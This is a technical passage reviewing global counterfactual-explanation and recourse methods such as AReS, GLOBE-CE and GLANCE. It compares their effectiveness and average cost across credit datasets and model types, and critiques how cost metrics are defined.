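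Older tree-specific methods can be very slow. Ahmed and colleagues ran Feature Tweak, which tries changes that lead to favourable leaves, on random forests with no depth limit. It reversed every decision, but took more than 11 hours to process at most 50 people from the Credit data.

Exact solvers provide the same kind of check for tree models that Ustun and colleagues' procedure provides for linear ones. A shared action can't have a lower cost for a person than their own lowest-cost action, so individual optima give a lower bound on the cost of any global method for the people it helps. Khouna and colleagues argue that this check is needed because heuristic searches on trees regularly return changes far larger than necessary, by factors of more than ten in earlier tests. Most of the boosted models in the GLANCE experiments are close in size to those Khouna and colleagues tested. The exception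 is the Default Credit model, which has 200 trees of depth 10.

### How much the models have learned

A model that always predicted the larger class would be right fairly often. The table compares this baseline with the test accuracies that Kavouras and colleagues report in the extended version of their paper. The HELOC baseline uses the 52.2% to 47.8% class split that Furman and colleagues report.

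| Dataset | Always the larger class | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 76% | 79.1% | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| COMPAS | 55% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Default Credit | 78% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| German Credit | 70% | 74.8% | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| HELOC | 52% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 73.0% |

The German Credit network beats the baseline by only 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation of its accuracy across the five folds (2.3 points). The baseline approves all 1,000 applicants and is correct for the 700 good customers. Refusing a bad customer adds one correct decision and refusing a good customer removes one, so an accuracy of 71.3% means that the network refuses just 13 more bad customers than good ones. If it refused 200 people, about 107 would be bad customers and 93 good. That is better than refusing people at random, since only 30%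 of applicants are bad customers, but nearly half of the people receiving advice on how to get a loan would be good customers who should already have been approved.

The scores on this network are still valid, since they count reversed decisions, but they are a poor guide to how a method would perform on a model that a bank would want to use. GLANCE had its lowest effectiveness in the study on this network, at 95.3%, compared with 100% on both of the other German Credit models.

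Kavouras and colleagues' logistic regression on Adult is also suspiciously weak. They capped its training at 100 iterations but allowed 1,000 or 3,000 for the other datasets, so it may have stopped before converging. By comparison, Ahmed and colleagues' linear model reached 81.9% on their version of Adult.

Boosted trees are clearly ahead only on Adult and, less certainly, on German Credit. On HELOC and Default Credit, logistic regression does as well or slightly better. A lender with such data could use the simpler model without losing accuracy, and would find recourse for its applicants much more easily.

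### The same method on different models

The results on HELOC show how much the type of model can matter. The next table uses figures from the AAAI version of the study by Kavouras and colleagues. It gives the share of refusals that each method reversed with at most four actions, followed by the average cost. One unit of cost is a move of one bin on a feature divided into ten bins. CET sorts people with a decision tree and assigns an action to each leaf, and Group-CF looks for counterfactuals that work for groups.

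| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLOBE-CE | 99.9% at 0.66 | 47.2% at 20.4 | 28.3% at 32.7 |
| GLANCE | 100% at 1.55 | 99.9% at 11.2 | 98.9% at 20.0 |
| CET | 100% at 3.57 | 86.8% at 8.67 | 86.8% at 12.5 |
| Group-CF | 90.6% at 2.40 | 80.4% at 3.09 | 78.4% at 5.63 |

On the logistic regression, GLOBE-CE looks like the best choice because it works for nearly everyone at less than half of GLANCE's cost. On the boosted trees, it fails for more than two-thirds of people, and its cost for the rest is higher than GLANCE's. A study that used only one of these models would have recommended a different method depending on which one it used.

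GLOBE-CE's main problem on the boosted trees seems to be its directions, rather than the limit of four actions. The method normally lets people travel many different distances, so Kavouras and colleagues also ran it without the limit. Its effectiveness rose to 84% on the HELOC network but was still only 30% on the boosted trees. GLANCE's 98.9% shows that suitable actions existed for nearly everyone. GLOBE-CE's low result fits the trees' step-shaped surface, where travelling further along a direction can stop helping. The three models also refuse partly different people, which may account for some of the gap.

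All four methods have their highest cost on the trees here, but this isn't true on every dataset. On Adult, Group-CF's average cost was 10.1 for the network and 1.4 for the trees. On German Credit, GLANCE's actions had the lowest cost for the trees.

Ahmed and colleagues claim, from their comparison of linear models and networks, that many methods are extremely sensitive to the type of model. They suggest that these methods either depend on the boundary being roughly straight or work poorly on a network's more complicated surface. As examples, they cite two methods on COMPAS, though their other results are more mixed. The validity of CFVAE, which generates altered records with a trained network, fell from 1.00 to 0.38. The validity of LARR, which fits a linear approximation around each person, fell from 1.00 to zero.

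| Method | COMPAS, linear | COMPAS, network | Credit, linear | Credit, network | Adult, linear | Adult, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LARR | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| PROBE | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Wachter | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Gravitational | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
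| Growing Spheres | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CFVAE is a weak example because it lost no validity on the other two datasets. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS test with four samples of refused people, its average validity on the network was 0.77. LARR scored zero in all four samples, so its failure on COMPAS is real, but it lost much less on the other datasets. By contrast, Gravitational, which pulls records towards the centre of the favourable class, improved from 0.10 to 0.80 on COMPAS.

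Of the 22 methods with results for both COMPAS models, 11 had lower validity on the network, nine had the same and two had higher. Validity was also lower on the network for nine of 22 methods on the Credit data and seven of 21 on Adult. Five methods had lower validity on the network for all three datasets: Wachter, PROBE, ClaPROAR, Revise and LARR. The first three follow gradients on the record itself, Revise optimises within a compressed representation of the data, and LARR relies on a linear approximation. Growing Spheres, which tries random records at increasing distances and needs only the model's decisions, never had lower validity on the network. The paper's explanation therefore seems right for some methods, but the use of gradients alone doesn't determine whether validity falls, since DiCE also uses them in this benchmark and kept a validity of 1.00 throughout.

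Ignatiev and colleagues tested three of these methods on both neural networks and boosted trees, using the same 3,755 records for each. They counted successes by feeding every altered record back into the model.

| Method | Success, boosted trees | Success, network | Mean features changed, boosted trees | Mean features changed, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.97% | 100% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 98.3% | 3.5 | 9.8 |
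| Wachter | 92.2% | 89.4% | 20.6 | 20.1 |

Boosted trees were no harder than networks by these measures, and Growing Spheres changed far fewer features on trees than on networks. It searches by random sampling, so it doesn't need a gradient and can handle the trees' stepwise output. Wachter's method normally needs a gradient, so the version that ran on the trees must have used some substitute. It changed about 20 features on datasets that averaged 27, so many that the result is hardly usable as advice. These methods are local, meaning they can find a separate change for each person, so their success on trees doesn't conflict with GLOBE-CE's failure to find directions that work for many people.

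### What the benchmarks leave out

The two large benchmarks of 2026 include no results for boosted trees. Ahmed and colleagues use a linear model, a standard neural network, a random forest and a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of several versions of itself. They test the random forest only with Feature Tweak and the Bayesian neural network only with CLUE, a method designed for models that estimate their own uncertainty, so methods can't be compared on either of these models.

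Furman and colleagues use logistic regression and a neural network, and their main results average over the two. They say this makes the results robust to the choice of model, and they put the full results in a supplement. An average can hide the differences that matter most to someone choosing a method. On COMPAS, LARR's scores of 1.00 and 0.00 would average to 0.50, the same as a method that helped half the people on each model. Yet LARR is worth considering only for a bank with a linear model, and a bank with a neural network should avoid it. GLOBE-CE's 99.9% and 47.2% on HELOC would average to 74%, which is far from both scores. Furman and colleagues report near-perfect validity for GLOBE-CE, but their average doesn't show how it would do on boosted trees.

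Some smaller studies include boosted trees. *P²CE* (2026), which introduces a local method, tests it on logistic regression, a neural network and LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, using German Credit, Default Credit and Adult. None of the 2026 comparisons discussed here tests a tabular foundation model, which is a large network trained in advance on many tables so that it can make predictions for a new table without separate training.

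## How the competing methods search for changes

Global methods recommend actions in two ways. Some divide the affected population into subgroups and assign one action to each, as a bank might if it wanted a policy for applicants under 30. Others return a short list of actions, and each person takes the easiest one that works for them. Kavouras and colleagues call these explicit and implicit explanations in an earlier version of their paper. Explicit explanations show an auditor which action each group must take, while implicit ones tend to require less effort because nobody is assigned an action when an easier one would work.

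### AReS: rules for subgroups

AReS gives its advice as rules, each made up of a subgroup, a current state and a recommended state. In an example from Ley and colleagues, the subgroup is men, the current state is a salary below $50,000, and the recommended state is a salary above $50,000. The two states must use the same features and differ in at least one value.

To find such rules, AReS first runs apriori, a standard algorithm that lists the combinations of feature values found together in at least a given share of the records. Rawal and Lakkaraju set this share at 1%. AReS then combines the listed items in threes and keeps the valid rules. Finally, it looks for the set of rules with the highest value of

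λ₂ × (people covered) − λ₁ × (people whose advice fails) − λ₃ × (feature costs) − λ₄ × (size of changes),

where the user chooses the four weights. Rawal and Lakkaraju allow at most 20 rules, ten subgroups and seven conditions per rule. The search starts from the best single rule, then adds, deletes or swaps rules for as long as the total improves. Someone who matches no rule gets no advice. Someone who matches several gets the rule with the highest success rate.

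The feature costs come from comparisons between pairs of features, because experts find it easier to say which of two features is harder to change than to give either one a numerical cost. The Bradley-Terry model turns these judgements into costs. If three-quarters of experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the two costs differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons at random in their experiments, so those costs don't reflect expert judgement.

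AReS has a weak mathematical guarantee. With *k* constraints, its search reaches at least about 1/(*k* + 2 + 1/*k*) of the best possible total, which is 19% for the three constraints here. Rawal and Lakkaraju use the same ratio to put an upper bound on the share of people who receive failing advice, assuming that the model offers everyone some recourse. With three constraints that bound is 81%, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting how well the method will do in practice.

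The number of combinations is the main practical problem. In one example from German Credit, apriori returned more than 2,000 items, which can form over eight billion triples. AReS also has to cut numerical features into bins. Wide bins produce unrealistic demands, but narrowing them creates more items to combine.

*Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022) introduced Fast AReS to address these problems. Fast AReS drops items whose combination of features occurs only once, because they cannot form a before-and-after pair with another item. It can also filter the data by a rule's conditions and run apriori again to find the advice, which gives better rules for numerical features. It then scores only a fixed number of rules, say 1,000, and passes the ones that help the most people to the final search. Ley and colleagues also tried a simpler objective, the share of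 decisions reversed minus a weighted cost. They consider AReS's formal guarantees largely misdirected effort, because even a polynomial-time search is slow when it starts from an enormous set of rules.

### CET and SOGAR: one action in each leaf

In *Counterfactual Explanation Trees*, Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a decision tree. Each person gets the single action in their leaf, and the questions on the path to that leaf explain why.

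CET has to choose together which action to put in each leaf and which people to send there. It chooses the actions with integer programming, a technique for finding the best solution to a problem with yes-or-no choices. To decide which people go to each leaf, it randomly changes the tree's questions and looks for improvements. One public implementation, whose documentation page is also titled *Counterfactual Explanation Trees*, defaults to 1,000 iterations and a depth of three, which allows up to eight leaves.

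CET minimises a weighted sum of cost and failures, and the user sets the weight γ. Suppose one action works for all ten people in a leaf at a cost of 5 each, and another works for eight of them at a cost of 1. If the sum is the average cost plus γ times the failure rate, the first action scores 5 and the second scores 1 + 0.2γ. CET then chooses the first action only if γ is above 20, and few users would know in advance whether to set it that high.

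Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, remove the need to choose a weight. Their method, SOGAR, lists all actions with up to three changes, tries each on every refused person, and stores the cost and the result. It then uses dynamic programming, which solves each small part of the problem once and reuses the answer, to find every tree that no other tree beats on both total cost and number of failures. The user can pick the trade-off they prefer from these trees.

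SOGAR's trees are optimal only for the actions on its list, the cut points it allows and the chosen depth. The list also grows quickly, since 50 possible single changes can form up to 20,875 actions of one to three changes. For 1,000 refused people, SOGAR would have to store about 21 million results. If it runs out of time, it returns the best trees found so far, without a guarantee that they are optimal.

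### Group-CF: one target for similar people

The idea for Group-CF came from focus groups with dairy farmers, who were testing software that predicts which cows will fall ill. A farmer might see five similar cows flagged at once, and one explanation for all five would be more useful than five different thresholds. Warren, Keane and colleagues built Group-CF to provide such explanations and demonstrated it on Adult in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023).

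Group-CF starts with a small pool of similar people who have the same unfavourable prediction. It runs a local method on each person and notes which features the counterfactuals change most often, such as education and weekly hours. It then draws values for those features from people with the favourable prediction, substitutes them into every record in the pool, and keeps the values that reverse the most predictions.

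Everyone in the pool gets the same target value, so some people may have to change more than others. In one of Warren and colleagues' examples, the advice is to work 50 hours a week. Tom works 43 hours and needs seven more, but Joe works 22 and needs 28 more. The final step depends only on how many decisions change, so Group-CF can select a doctorate as the target even when a bachelor's degree would have been enough for most of the pool.

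### GLOBE-CE: one direction, different distances

GLOBE-CE changes everyone's record in the same direction but by different amounts. If *x* is a person's record and δ is the direction, the counterfactual is *x* + *k*δ, where *k* is that person's step size. For example, if δ is £1,000 more income and £500 less debt, someone with *k* = 2 needs £2,000 more income and £1,000 less debt.

Ley and colleagues sample many random directions, scale each to a cost of two units, apply it to all refused people and keep the one that reverses the most decisions. For each person, they then try step sizes from 0 to 5 and record the smallest that works. The largest step costs ten units, equivalent to moving a numerical feature across its whole range, which they take as the limit of what is feasible. The direction that reverses the most decisions at a cost of two may not be the best for people further from approval,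 which may be one reason for GLOBE-CE's poor results on boosted trees.

dGLOBE-CE, the version with several directions, picks them one at a time, each time choosing the direction that reaches the most people missed by the earlier ones. Ley and colleagues use three directions.

To change a person's category, GLOBE-CE adds a direction to the category columns and then assigns the person to the category with the largest number. Suppose housing has four categories and the direction is (0, −1, 1, 0.5), scaled by *k*. A person in the second category starts as (0, 1, 0, 0) and becomes (0, 1 − *k*, *k*, 0.5*k*), so they switch to the third category once *k* exceeds 0.5. People in the first category switch to the third when *k* exceeds 1, and those in the fourth when it exceeds 2. Ley and colleagues prove that everyone whose category changes along one direction ends up in the same new category, so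 a single direction can't move tenants into ownership and owners into free housing.

In their German Credit example of one such direction, moving refused applicants to the fourth account status reverses 81.2% of the decisions, and changes to telephone and employment raise this to 93.9%. The fourth status is presumably the one that the faulty 1994 documentation mislabels as having no checking account.

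Random sampling needs only the model's decisions, but GLOBE-CE can also use more information about the model. For a neural network, it can follow the gradient to a direction that works well on average over all refused people. For boosted trees, it can sample more often from the features that the trees rely on most.

### GLANCE: merging people who need similar changes

GLANCE returns a short list of fixed actions. It first divides the refused people into many small clusters with similar records. For each cluster, it computes the average record and uses a local method to find several different actions that would get this average record approved. These actions become the candidates.

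GLANCE then merges clusters until only as many remain as the action budget allows. At each step it merges the two clusters for which the distance between their average records plus the distance between their average actions is smallest. Two groups of applicants with quite different records can therefore end up together if, say, both mainly need to reduce their debt. Kavouras and colleagues include the distance between actions because clustering on records alone can group people who need very different changes, so that no single action would suit them all.

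A merged cluster keeps the candidates of both its parts. At the end, GLANCE selects the candidate from each cluster that reverses the most decisions there. This step ignores cost, so GLANCE would select an action that works for everyone at an average cost of 2.3 over one that works for 98% at a cost of 1. People can still choose any action on the final list, and some will find a lower-cost action that GLANCE selected for another cluster.

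### A direction is not an action

GLOBE-CE and GLANCE solve different problems, as the GLANCE example with two refused people shows. Kavouras and colleagues draw the example without numbers, but an invented loan model gives the same pattern. The model approves anyone who earns at least £30,000 and owes at most £5,000. Ann earns £26,000 and owes £4,000, while Ben earns £32,000 and owes £8,000. The cost of a change is its straight-line distance, with each £1,000 counted as one unit.

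The smallest action that helps Ann is to earn £4,000 more, which has size 4. The smallest that helps Ben is to owe £3,000 less, which has size 3. Neither action helps the other person. The smallest single action that helps both combines the two changes and has size √(4² + 3²) = 5, which is more than either person needs individually.

With a direction, Ann and Ben can stop at different points. The direction with the lowest total cost reduces debt by about £910 for every £1,000 of extra income. Ann has to follow it until her income has risen by £4,000, at a cost of 5.4, and Ben until his debt has fallen by £3,000, at a cost of 4.5. Their total is 9.9, slightly less than the total of 10 for the shared action. But they are now making two different changes, and if we allow two fixed actions, each can take their own lowest-cost action, for a total of 7. If we allow only one fixed action along this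 direction, it has to cost at least 5.4 to help them both, which is more than the shared action costs.

Ley and colleagues argue for directions because a fixed action forces a trade-off between reach and cost. Suppose three people need to move 1, 2 and 9 units along the same direction to be approved. A fixed action of 2 units isn't enough for the third person, and one of 9 units makes the first person change nine times as much as necessary. If each person moves only as far as they need to, all three are approved at an average cost of 4. Ley and colleagues add that auditors need costs close to the minimum. A method that overstates the cost for one group more than for another can suggest a bias the model doesn't have, or hide one it does.

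Kavouras and colleagues object that each step size is a separate action. When they ran GLOBE-CE without a limit, it used an average of 545 different actions for the logistic regression on Adult and 513 on HELOC. On German Credit it used just 1.5 to 4.2, probably because most of that dataset's features are categorical and switch at only a few step sizes. They also object that a direction has no endpoint, so people can't tell from it how much they need to change.

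The strength of the second objection depends on how people receive the results. GLOBE-CE calculates a step size for every refused person, and a bank could send each applicant theirs. The objection is stronger for printed general advice, where "earn more and owe less" is of little use without amounts. An auditor comparing two groups might be satisfied with one direction and a chart of the distances, which is how Ley and colleagues present their results. Someone designing a support programme with four fixed options would need something like GLANCE.

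### Why choosing a few actions is hard

Kavouras and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of actions is NP-hard by showing that it contains maximum coverage, an older problem already known to be NP-hard. In maximum coverage, the goal is to pick *s* sets from a collection so that together they include as many different elements as possible. This becomes a recourse problem if each element is a refused person and each set is an action that works for exactly the people in it. The actions that help the most people are then the sets that cover the most elements, so a fast method for choosing actions would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

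Picking the most effective action first doesn't always work. Suppose there are six people and a budget of two actions:

| Action | People it helps |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

A greedy method picks A first because it helps the most people. Adding B or C then brings the total to five, but B and C together help all six. On effectiveness alone, a greedy choice always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Average cost has no such guarantee, because it is calculated only over the people with recourse. If one action helps 50 people at a cost of 1 each, adding another that helps 50 more at a cost of 5 each raises the average from 1 to 3, even though nobody is worse off.

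The hardness proof applies when the budget can grow with the problem. With a fixed budget of four, the number of possible sets grows only with the fourth power of the number of candidates, so trying them all is feasible for a short list. In practice, the bigger difficulty is generating the candidates, because no list is given. Even one numerical feature can be changed in endless ways, and a method can't choose a good action it never generated.

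### Local methods

GLANCE and Group-CF both use a local method to generate candidate changes, which was DiCE in their published experiments. Local methods have an easier task because they need to find only one good change for one person. They differ mostly in where they search for it.

**Gradients.** The method of Wachter and colleagues searches for an altered record *x*′ that minimises λ(*f*(*x*′) − 1)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′), where *f* is the predicted probability of the favourable outcome and *d* is the distance from the original record *x*. The first term pulls the record towards approval, and the second keeps it close to the original. For example, suppose the model is the earlier logistic regression with weights (2, 1) and intercept −5, and the applicant is at (1, 1). With λ = 10, squared straight-line distance and a step size of 0.1, the first gradient step moves the applicant to about (1.37,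 1.18) and raises the probability of approval from 12% to 25%. If λ is too small, the search settles at a record that would still be refused, so the method increases λ and repeats the search.

DiCE searches for several counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for differences between them, so an applicant might see one option based on income and another based on debt. For two counterfactuals at distance *d*, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is zero if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. DiCE can also change features at random and test the results, which requires no gradient. The GLANCE experiments used this random search.

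Trees have no useful gradient, so *FOCUS* (2019) replaces each sharp test with a smooth curve. The score then rises gradually around £32,000 instead of jumping there, and the search can follow the slope. The original trees still determine the final result, so a record that passes under the smooth version may fail.

**Learned generators.** C-CHVAE trains a neural network to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild records from them. Suppose an applicant's record compresses to (0.2, −0.5). The method tries points at increasing distances from there, rebuilds a record from each and runs the credit model on it. It keeps the immutable features fixed and returns the approved record whose compressed numbers are closest to the applicant's. That record may not be the one that requires the smallest change from the applicant. Rebuilt records tend to look like real ones if the network has learned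 the data well.

FACE searches among real past records. It links records that are close together, counting links through sparsely populated regions as longer, and finds the shortest path from the applicant to a record that the model approves with enough confidence. Suppose one approved record is two units away with nobody in between, and another can be reached through a neighbour in steps of 1 and 1.2 units. FACE would choose the second, although the actual distance is greater, because each step leads to another person's record. It fails when no path exists, which is more likely on a small dataset.

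Kavouras and colleagues also tested a simpler way to generate candidates for GLANCE. The method finds the approved people nearest to the applicant, then checks points on the straight line towards each of them for a closer one that the model would also approve. The change can be smaller, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be a real record.

**Solvers.** A solver needs the whole model written as equations. For the earlier pair of trees, *y* is 1 if income passes £32,000 and 0 otherwise, and *z* is defined the same way for £45,000. The score is −1.1 + 1.2*y* + *z*, and *z* can be 1 only if *y* is 1. The solver looks for the smallest rise in income that makes the score positive. For an applicant on £25,000, the solution is a rise of £7,000, which gives *y* = 1 and *z* = 0.

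Real models have hundreds of trees, so the number of yes-or-no variables matters. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021), the number needed for each tree grows only with the logarithm of the tree's size. Five variables can identify any of 32 leaves, because five left or right turns lead to each leaf. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) gives exact algorithms for single trees whose tests can combine several features.

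A solver can also minimise a cost other than plain distance. Kanamori (2022), in *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization*, describes DACE, whose cost accounts for how features vary together and penalises isolated records. If income and savings normally rise together, a plan that raises both can have a lower cost than one that raises income alone. Minimising this cost exactly requires many variables, so Kanamori also uses an approximation that is easier to solve.

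### What each method needs from the model

Methods that need only a model's decisions can run on any model, but they may need many decisions. If GLANCE started with 100 clusters, generated ten actions for each and tried every action on 1,000 people, it would need a million. A bank can easily get these from its own model, but an outside auditor who has to submit applications one at a time cannot. Gradient methods need a model with a usable slope, and solvers need its full structure. Researchers sometimes get around these requirements by explaining a simpler copy of the model. Rawal and Lakkaraju fitted linear approximations to neural networks and ran the linear procedure of Ustun and colleagues on those, but the proof of lowest cost then applies only to the approximations.

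| Method | What it returns | What it optimises | Access needed and models it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AReS | Rules for subgroups | Weighted sum of coverage, failures and costs | Decisions; any model |
| Fast AReS | Rules for subgroups | The same sum, or share reversed minus weighted cost | Decisions; any model |
| CET | A tree with one action per leaf | Weighted sum of cost and failures | A form that a solver can use; run on linear models, networks and boosted trees |
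| SOGAR | Many trees, each with a different trade-off | Total cost and number of failures, kept separate | Decisions; any model |
| Group-CF | Target values shared by similar people | Number of decisions reversed in the group | Decisions, plus whatever its local method needs |
| GLOBE-CE | One direction and a distance for each person | Decisions reversed at a fixed cost, then each person's distance | Decisions; any model |
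| dGLOBE-CE | Several directions, with distances | Extra people reached by each new direction | Decisions; any model |
| GLANCE | A short list of fixed actions | Decisions reversed in each merged cluster | Decisions, plus whatever its local method needs |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | One altered record | Desired prediction and short distance | Gradients; linear models and networks |
| DiCE | Several altered records | Desired prediction, short distance and variety | Gradients, or decisions alone in random mode |
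| C-CHVAE | One generated record | Smallest change in the compressed record | Decisions and training data; any model |
| FACE | A real record and a path to it | Shortest path through well-populated regions | Predicted probabilities and past records; any model that gives probabilities |
| Solver-based methods | The cheapest permitted change | The chosen cost, with proof | Full structure; linear models, trees and small networks |

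## Measuring effectiveness and cost

These methods optimise different things, so a comparison has to score their results with a single set of formulas. Kavouras and colleagues begin with one refused person. If *C* is the set of actions that a method returns, the recourse cost of person *x* is

rc(*C*, *x*) = min { cost(*a*, *x*) : *a* in *C* and *h*(*a*(*x*)) = 1 },

which is the cost of the cheapest action in the set that gets this person approved. Suppose a set has three actions, which would cost an applicant 1, 2 and 3 units, and the one that costs 1 doesn't change the decision but the other two do. The applicant's recourse cost is 2. If none of the three works, the applicant has no recourse cost at all.

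The scores for the whole population build on this. If the affected population has *N* people and *R* of them have a recourse cost, then

effectiveness = *R* / *N*

average cost = (sum of the *R* recourse costs) / *R*.

Effectiveness and average cost have different denominators. Kavouras and colleagues describe average cost as an average over the affected population, but their formula divides by *R*. A person whom no action helps therefore lowers effectiveness but does not affect average cost.

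Kavouras and colleagues look for sets within the action budget, *s*, that have high effectiveness and low average cost. They justify a small budget partly with a survey of 55 people, mostly doctoral students and machine learning researchers. The participants preferred GLANCE's sets of three actions to GLOBE-CE's default sets of 58 to 526, although the larger sets helped more people at a lower cost.

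A budget of four limits different things in different methods. In the 2024 version of the study, Kavouras and colleagues allowed CET four leaves and GLOBE-CE four distances along its direction. They allowed dGLOBE-CE four directions with up to two distances each, or as many as eight actions.

Raising the budget from four actions to eight can't make the best achievable result worse, because a method could still return the same four actions. With eight actions, GLANCE still helped everyone refused by the COMPAS network, and its average cost fell from 2.34 to 1.77. Group-CF also helped everyone, but its average cost rose from 4.48 to 5.65. It evidently doesn't keep its earlier actions when the budget grows, though its costs varied so much between folds that the rise could be chance.

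### What one unit of cost means

Kavouras and colleagues take their unit of cost from GLOBE-CE, where a changed category adds one unit and a numeric value adds one unit for each bin it changes by. Fractions of a bin count too, so changing from renting to owning and raising a numeric value by half a bin has a total cost of 1.5 units.

GLOBE-CE can change a numeric feature by any amount, so it uses the bins from AReS only to measure the size of a change. Ley and colleagues have released their code, and another library includes a copy. In that copy, each category column has a weight of 0.5, so switching from one category to another, which changes two columns, has a cost of one unit.

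Both papers describe the bins in two incompatible ways. Ley and colleagues refer to ten equal intervals in one place and a cost per decile in others, and Kavouras and colleagues use "10 equal bins" and "decile" in the same sentence. Equal intervals all have the same width, which is the feature's range divided by the number of bins, according to the documentation for Feature-engine's *EqualWidthDiscretiser*, a data preparation tool. Deciles hold equal numbers of people, so they are narrow where values are common and wide where they are rare. Google's *Numerical data*, a guide to preparing features, recommends equal-count bins for skewed data.

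The choice of bins matters a great deal for income because income is skewed. Suppose applicants earn between £0 and £500,000, and the decile boundaries are £12,000, £16,000, £20,000, £24,000, £28,000, £33,000, £39,000, £47,000 and £62,000. With ten equal-width bins, each bin covers £50,000, so a raise from £30,000 to £45,000 has a cost of 15/50 = 0.3 units.

With equal-count bins, £30,000 is at position 5.4, two-fifths of the way through the sixth bin, and £45,000 is at position 7.75, three-quarters of the way through the eighth. The same raise therefore has a cost of 2.35 units. For a high earner, the difference is reversed, because the top decile runs from £62,000 to £500,000.

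| Raise | Cost with equal-width bins | Cost with equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 to £45,000 | 0.30 | 2.35 |
| £150,000 to £250,000 | 2.00 | 0.23 |

The £15,000 raise would count as less than a third of the cost of changing one's telephone status with equal-width bins, but more than twice that cost with equal-count bins.

The deciles in these papers seem to be equal-width bins, each covering a tenth of the feature's range. In an appendix, Ley and colleagues describe their bins as evenly spaced and contrast them with quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of people. The copied code also allows only one bin width per feature, while quantile bins on skewed data would need ten different widths.

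For numerical features, measuring cost in ten equal-width bins is min-max scaling multiplied by ten. Crossing a feature's whole range therefore adds ten units to the cost, while changing a category adds one. Equal-width bins are sensitive to extreme values. Adding one applicant with an income of £1 million to the dataset would double the width of each income bin and halve the measured cost of everyone else's raises.

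If users don't supply bin widths, the copied code uses a default that could mislead them. It assigns a cost of one to each unit of change in the feature's stored value. On data scaled to run from 0 to 1, a change across the whole range then has a cost of one instead of ten. Average costs from two studies are therefore hard to compare, even when both report using GLOBE-CE's measure.

Costs are also hard to compare across datasets. With boosted trees, GLANCE's average cost was 1.06 on German Credit and 19.99 on HELOC. On German Credit, switching a single category, at a cost of one, is often enough to reverse the decision. Kavouras and colleagues attribute the high costs on HELOC to its lack of categorical features. These figures don't mean that HELOC applicants would need nineteen times as much effort.

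### How average cost can mislead

Suppose a model refuses ten applicants. Method A returns one action, which costs 1 and works for five of them. Method B returns the same action plus a second one, which costs 4 and works for the other five.

| | Effectiveness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 5/10 = 50% | (5 × 1)/5 = 1 |
| Method B | 10/10 = 100% | (5 × 1 + 5 × 4)/10 = 2.5 |

The second action raises B's average cost to two and a half times A's without making anyone worse off. A developer could improve B's cost score by deleting that action.

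In published results on the Adult data with a neural network, Fast AReS had the lowest average cost of any method, 1.0, but helped only 12.4% of the refused people. GLANCE helped all of them at an average cost of 4.6. GLANCE could have matched Fast AReS's costs for the people Fast AReS helped and still averaged 4.6 overall, if its changes for everyone else cost about 5.1 on average. The scores are therefore consistent with GLANCE being at least as good as Fast AReS for every person.

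Fast AReS's average cost stayed between 1.0 and 1.24 across all five datasets and three models, while its effectiveness ranged from 6% to 75%. Kavouras and colleagues point out that low costs are easier to achieve for a small group, especially one close to the decision boundary. A low average can just mean the method found recourse for the people who needed the least change.

If a method finds no successful counterfactual for anyone, the formula gives an average cost of 0/0, which is undefined. The copied GLOBE-CE code instead returns zero, the best possible cost.

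### Counting the people left out

One remedy is to plot, for each cost, the share of refused people who can reverse their decision at that cost or less. The curves for methods A and B both rise to 50% at a cost of 1, but A's stays there while B's rises to 100% at a cost of 4. B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good whatever a person's cost limit.

Ley and colleagues draw such curves for GLOBE-CE, and Kavouras and colleagues use one to compare methods on COMPAS with boosted trees. GLOBE-CE did well there with its default of 67 actions, but when Kavouras and colleagues limited it to three, its effectiveness fell sharply and its average cost rose. GLANCE did well on both measures with three actions.

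The curves of effectiveness against cost for two methods can cross, and then the better method depends on how much cost people can bear. One method might help 60% of people at a cost of 1 and no more at higher costs, while another helps 20% at a cost of 1 and everyone at a cost of 3. A study with five datasets and three models would also need fifteen graphs, one for each combination.

Another remedy is to compare methods when they help the same share of people. If method B used only its cheaper action, it would help five applicants at an average cost of 1, the same as A. Kavouras and colleagues similarly limited GLANCE's effectiveness to roughly that of each competitor. On the Adult network, the limited version helped 26.6% of people at an average cost of 0.66, a higher share and a lower cost than Fast AReS.

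Kavouras and colleagues write that GLANCE dominates all the other methods under these conditions, but the results in the 2024 version of their paper include exceptions. On HELOC with boosted trees, Group-CF helped 78.4% of people at an average cost of 5.63, while the limited GLANCE helped 82.5% but at 8.45. These runs also seem to differ from the main ones in some other way. With a 100% target on the Adult network, GLANCE's average cost was 1.73, compared with 4.6 in the main results.

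Two equally effective methods may help different people. If one helps the half of the population closest to approval and the other helps the half furthest away, the first will probably have a lower average cost, but an auditor might find the second more useful.

An evaluator who wants a single number can give each person left out a fixed cost, *P*, and average over everybody:

penalised cost = effectiveness × average cost + (1 − effectiveness) × *P*.

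Method A then scores 0.5 + 0.5*P* and method B scores 2.5, so B is better whenever *P* is above 4, which is the cost of the extra action. If *P* is 10, for example, A scores 5.5.

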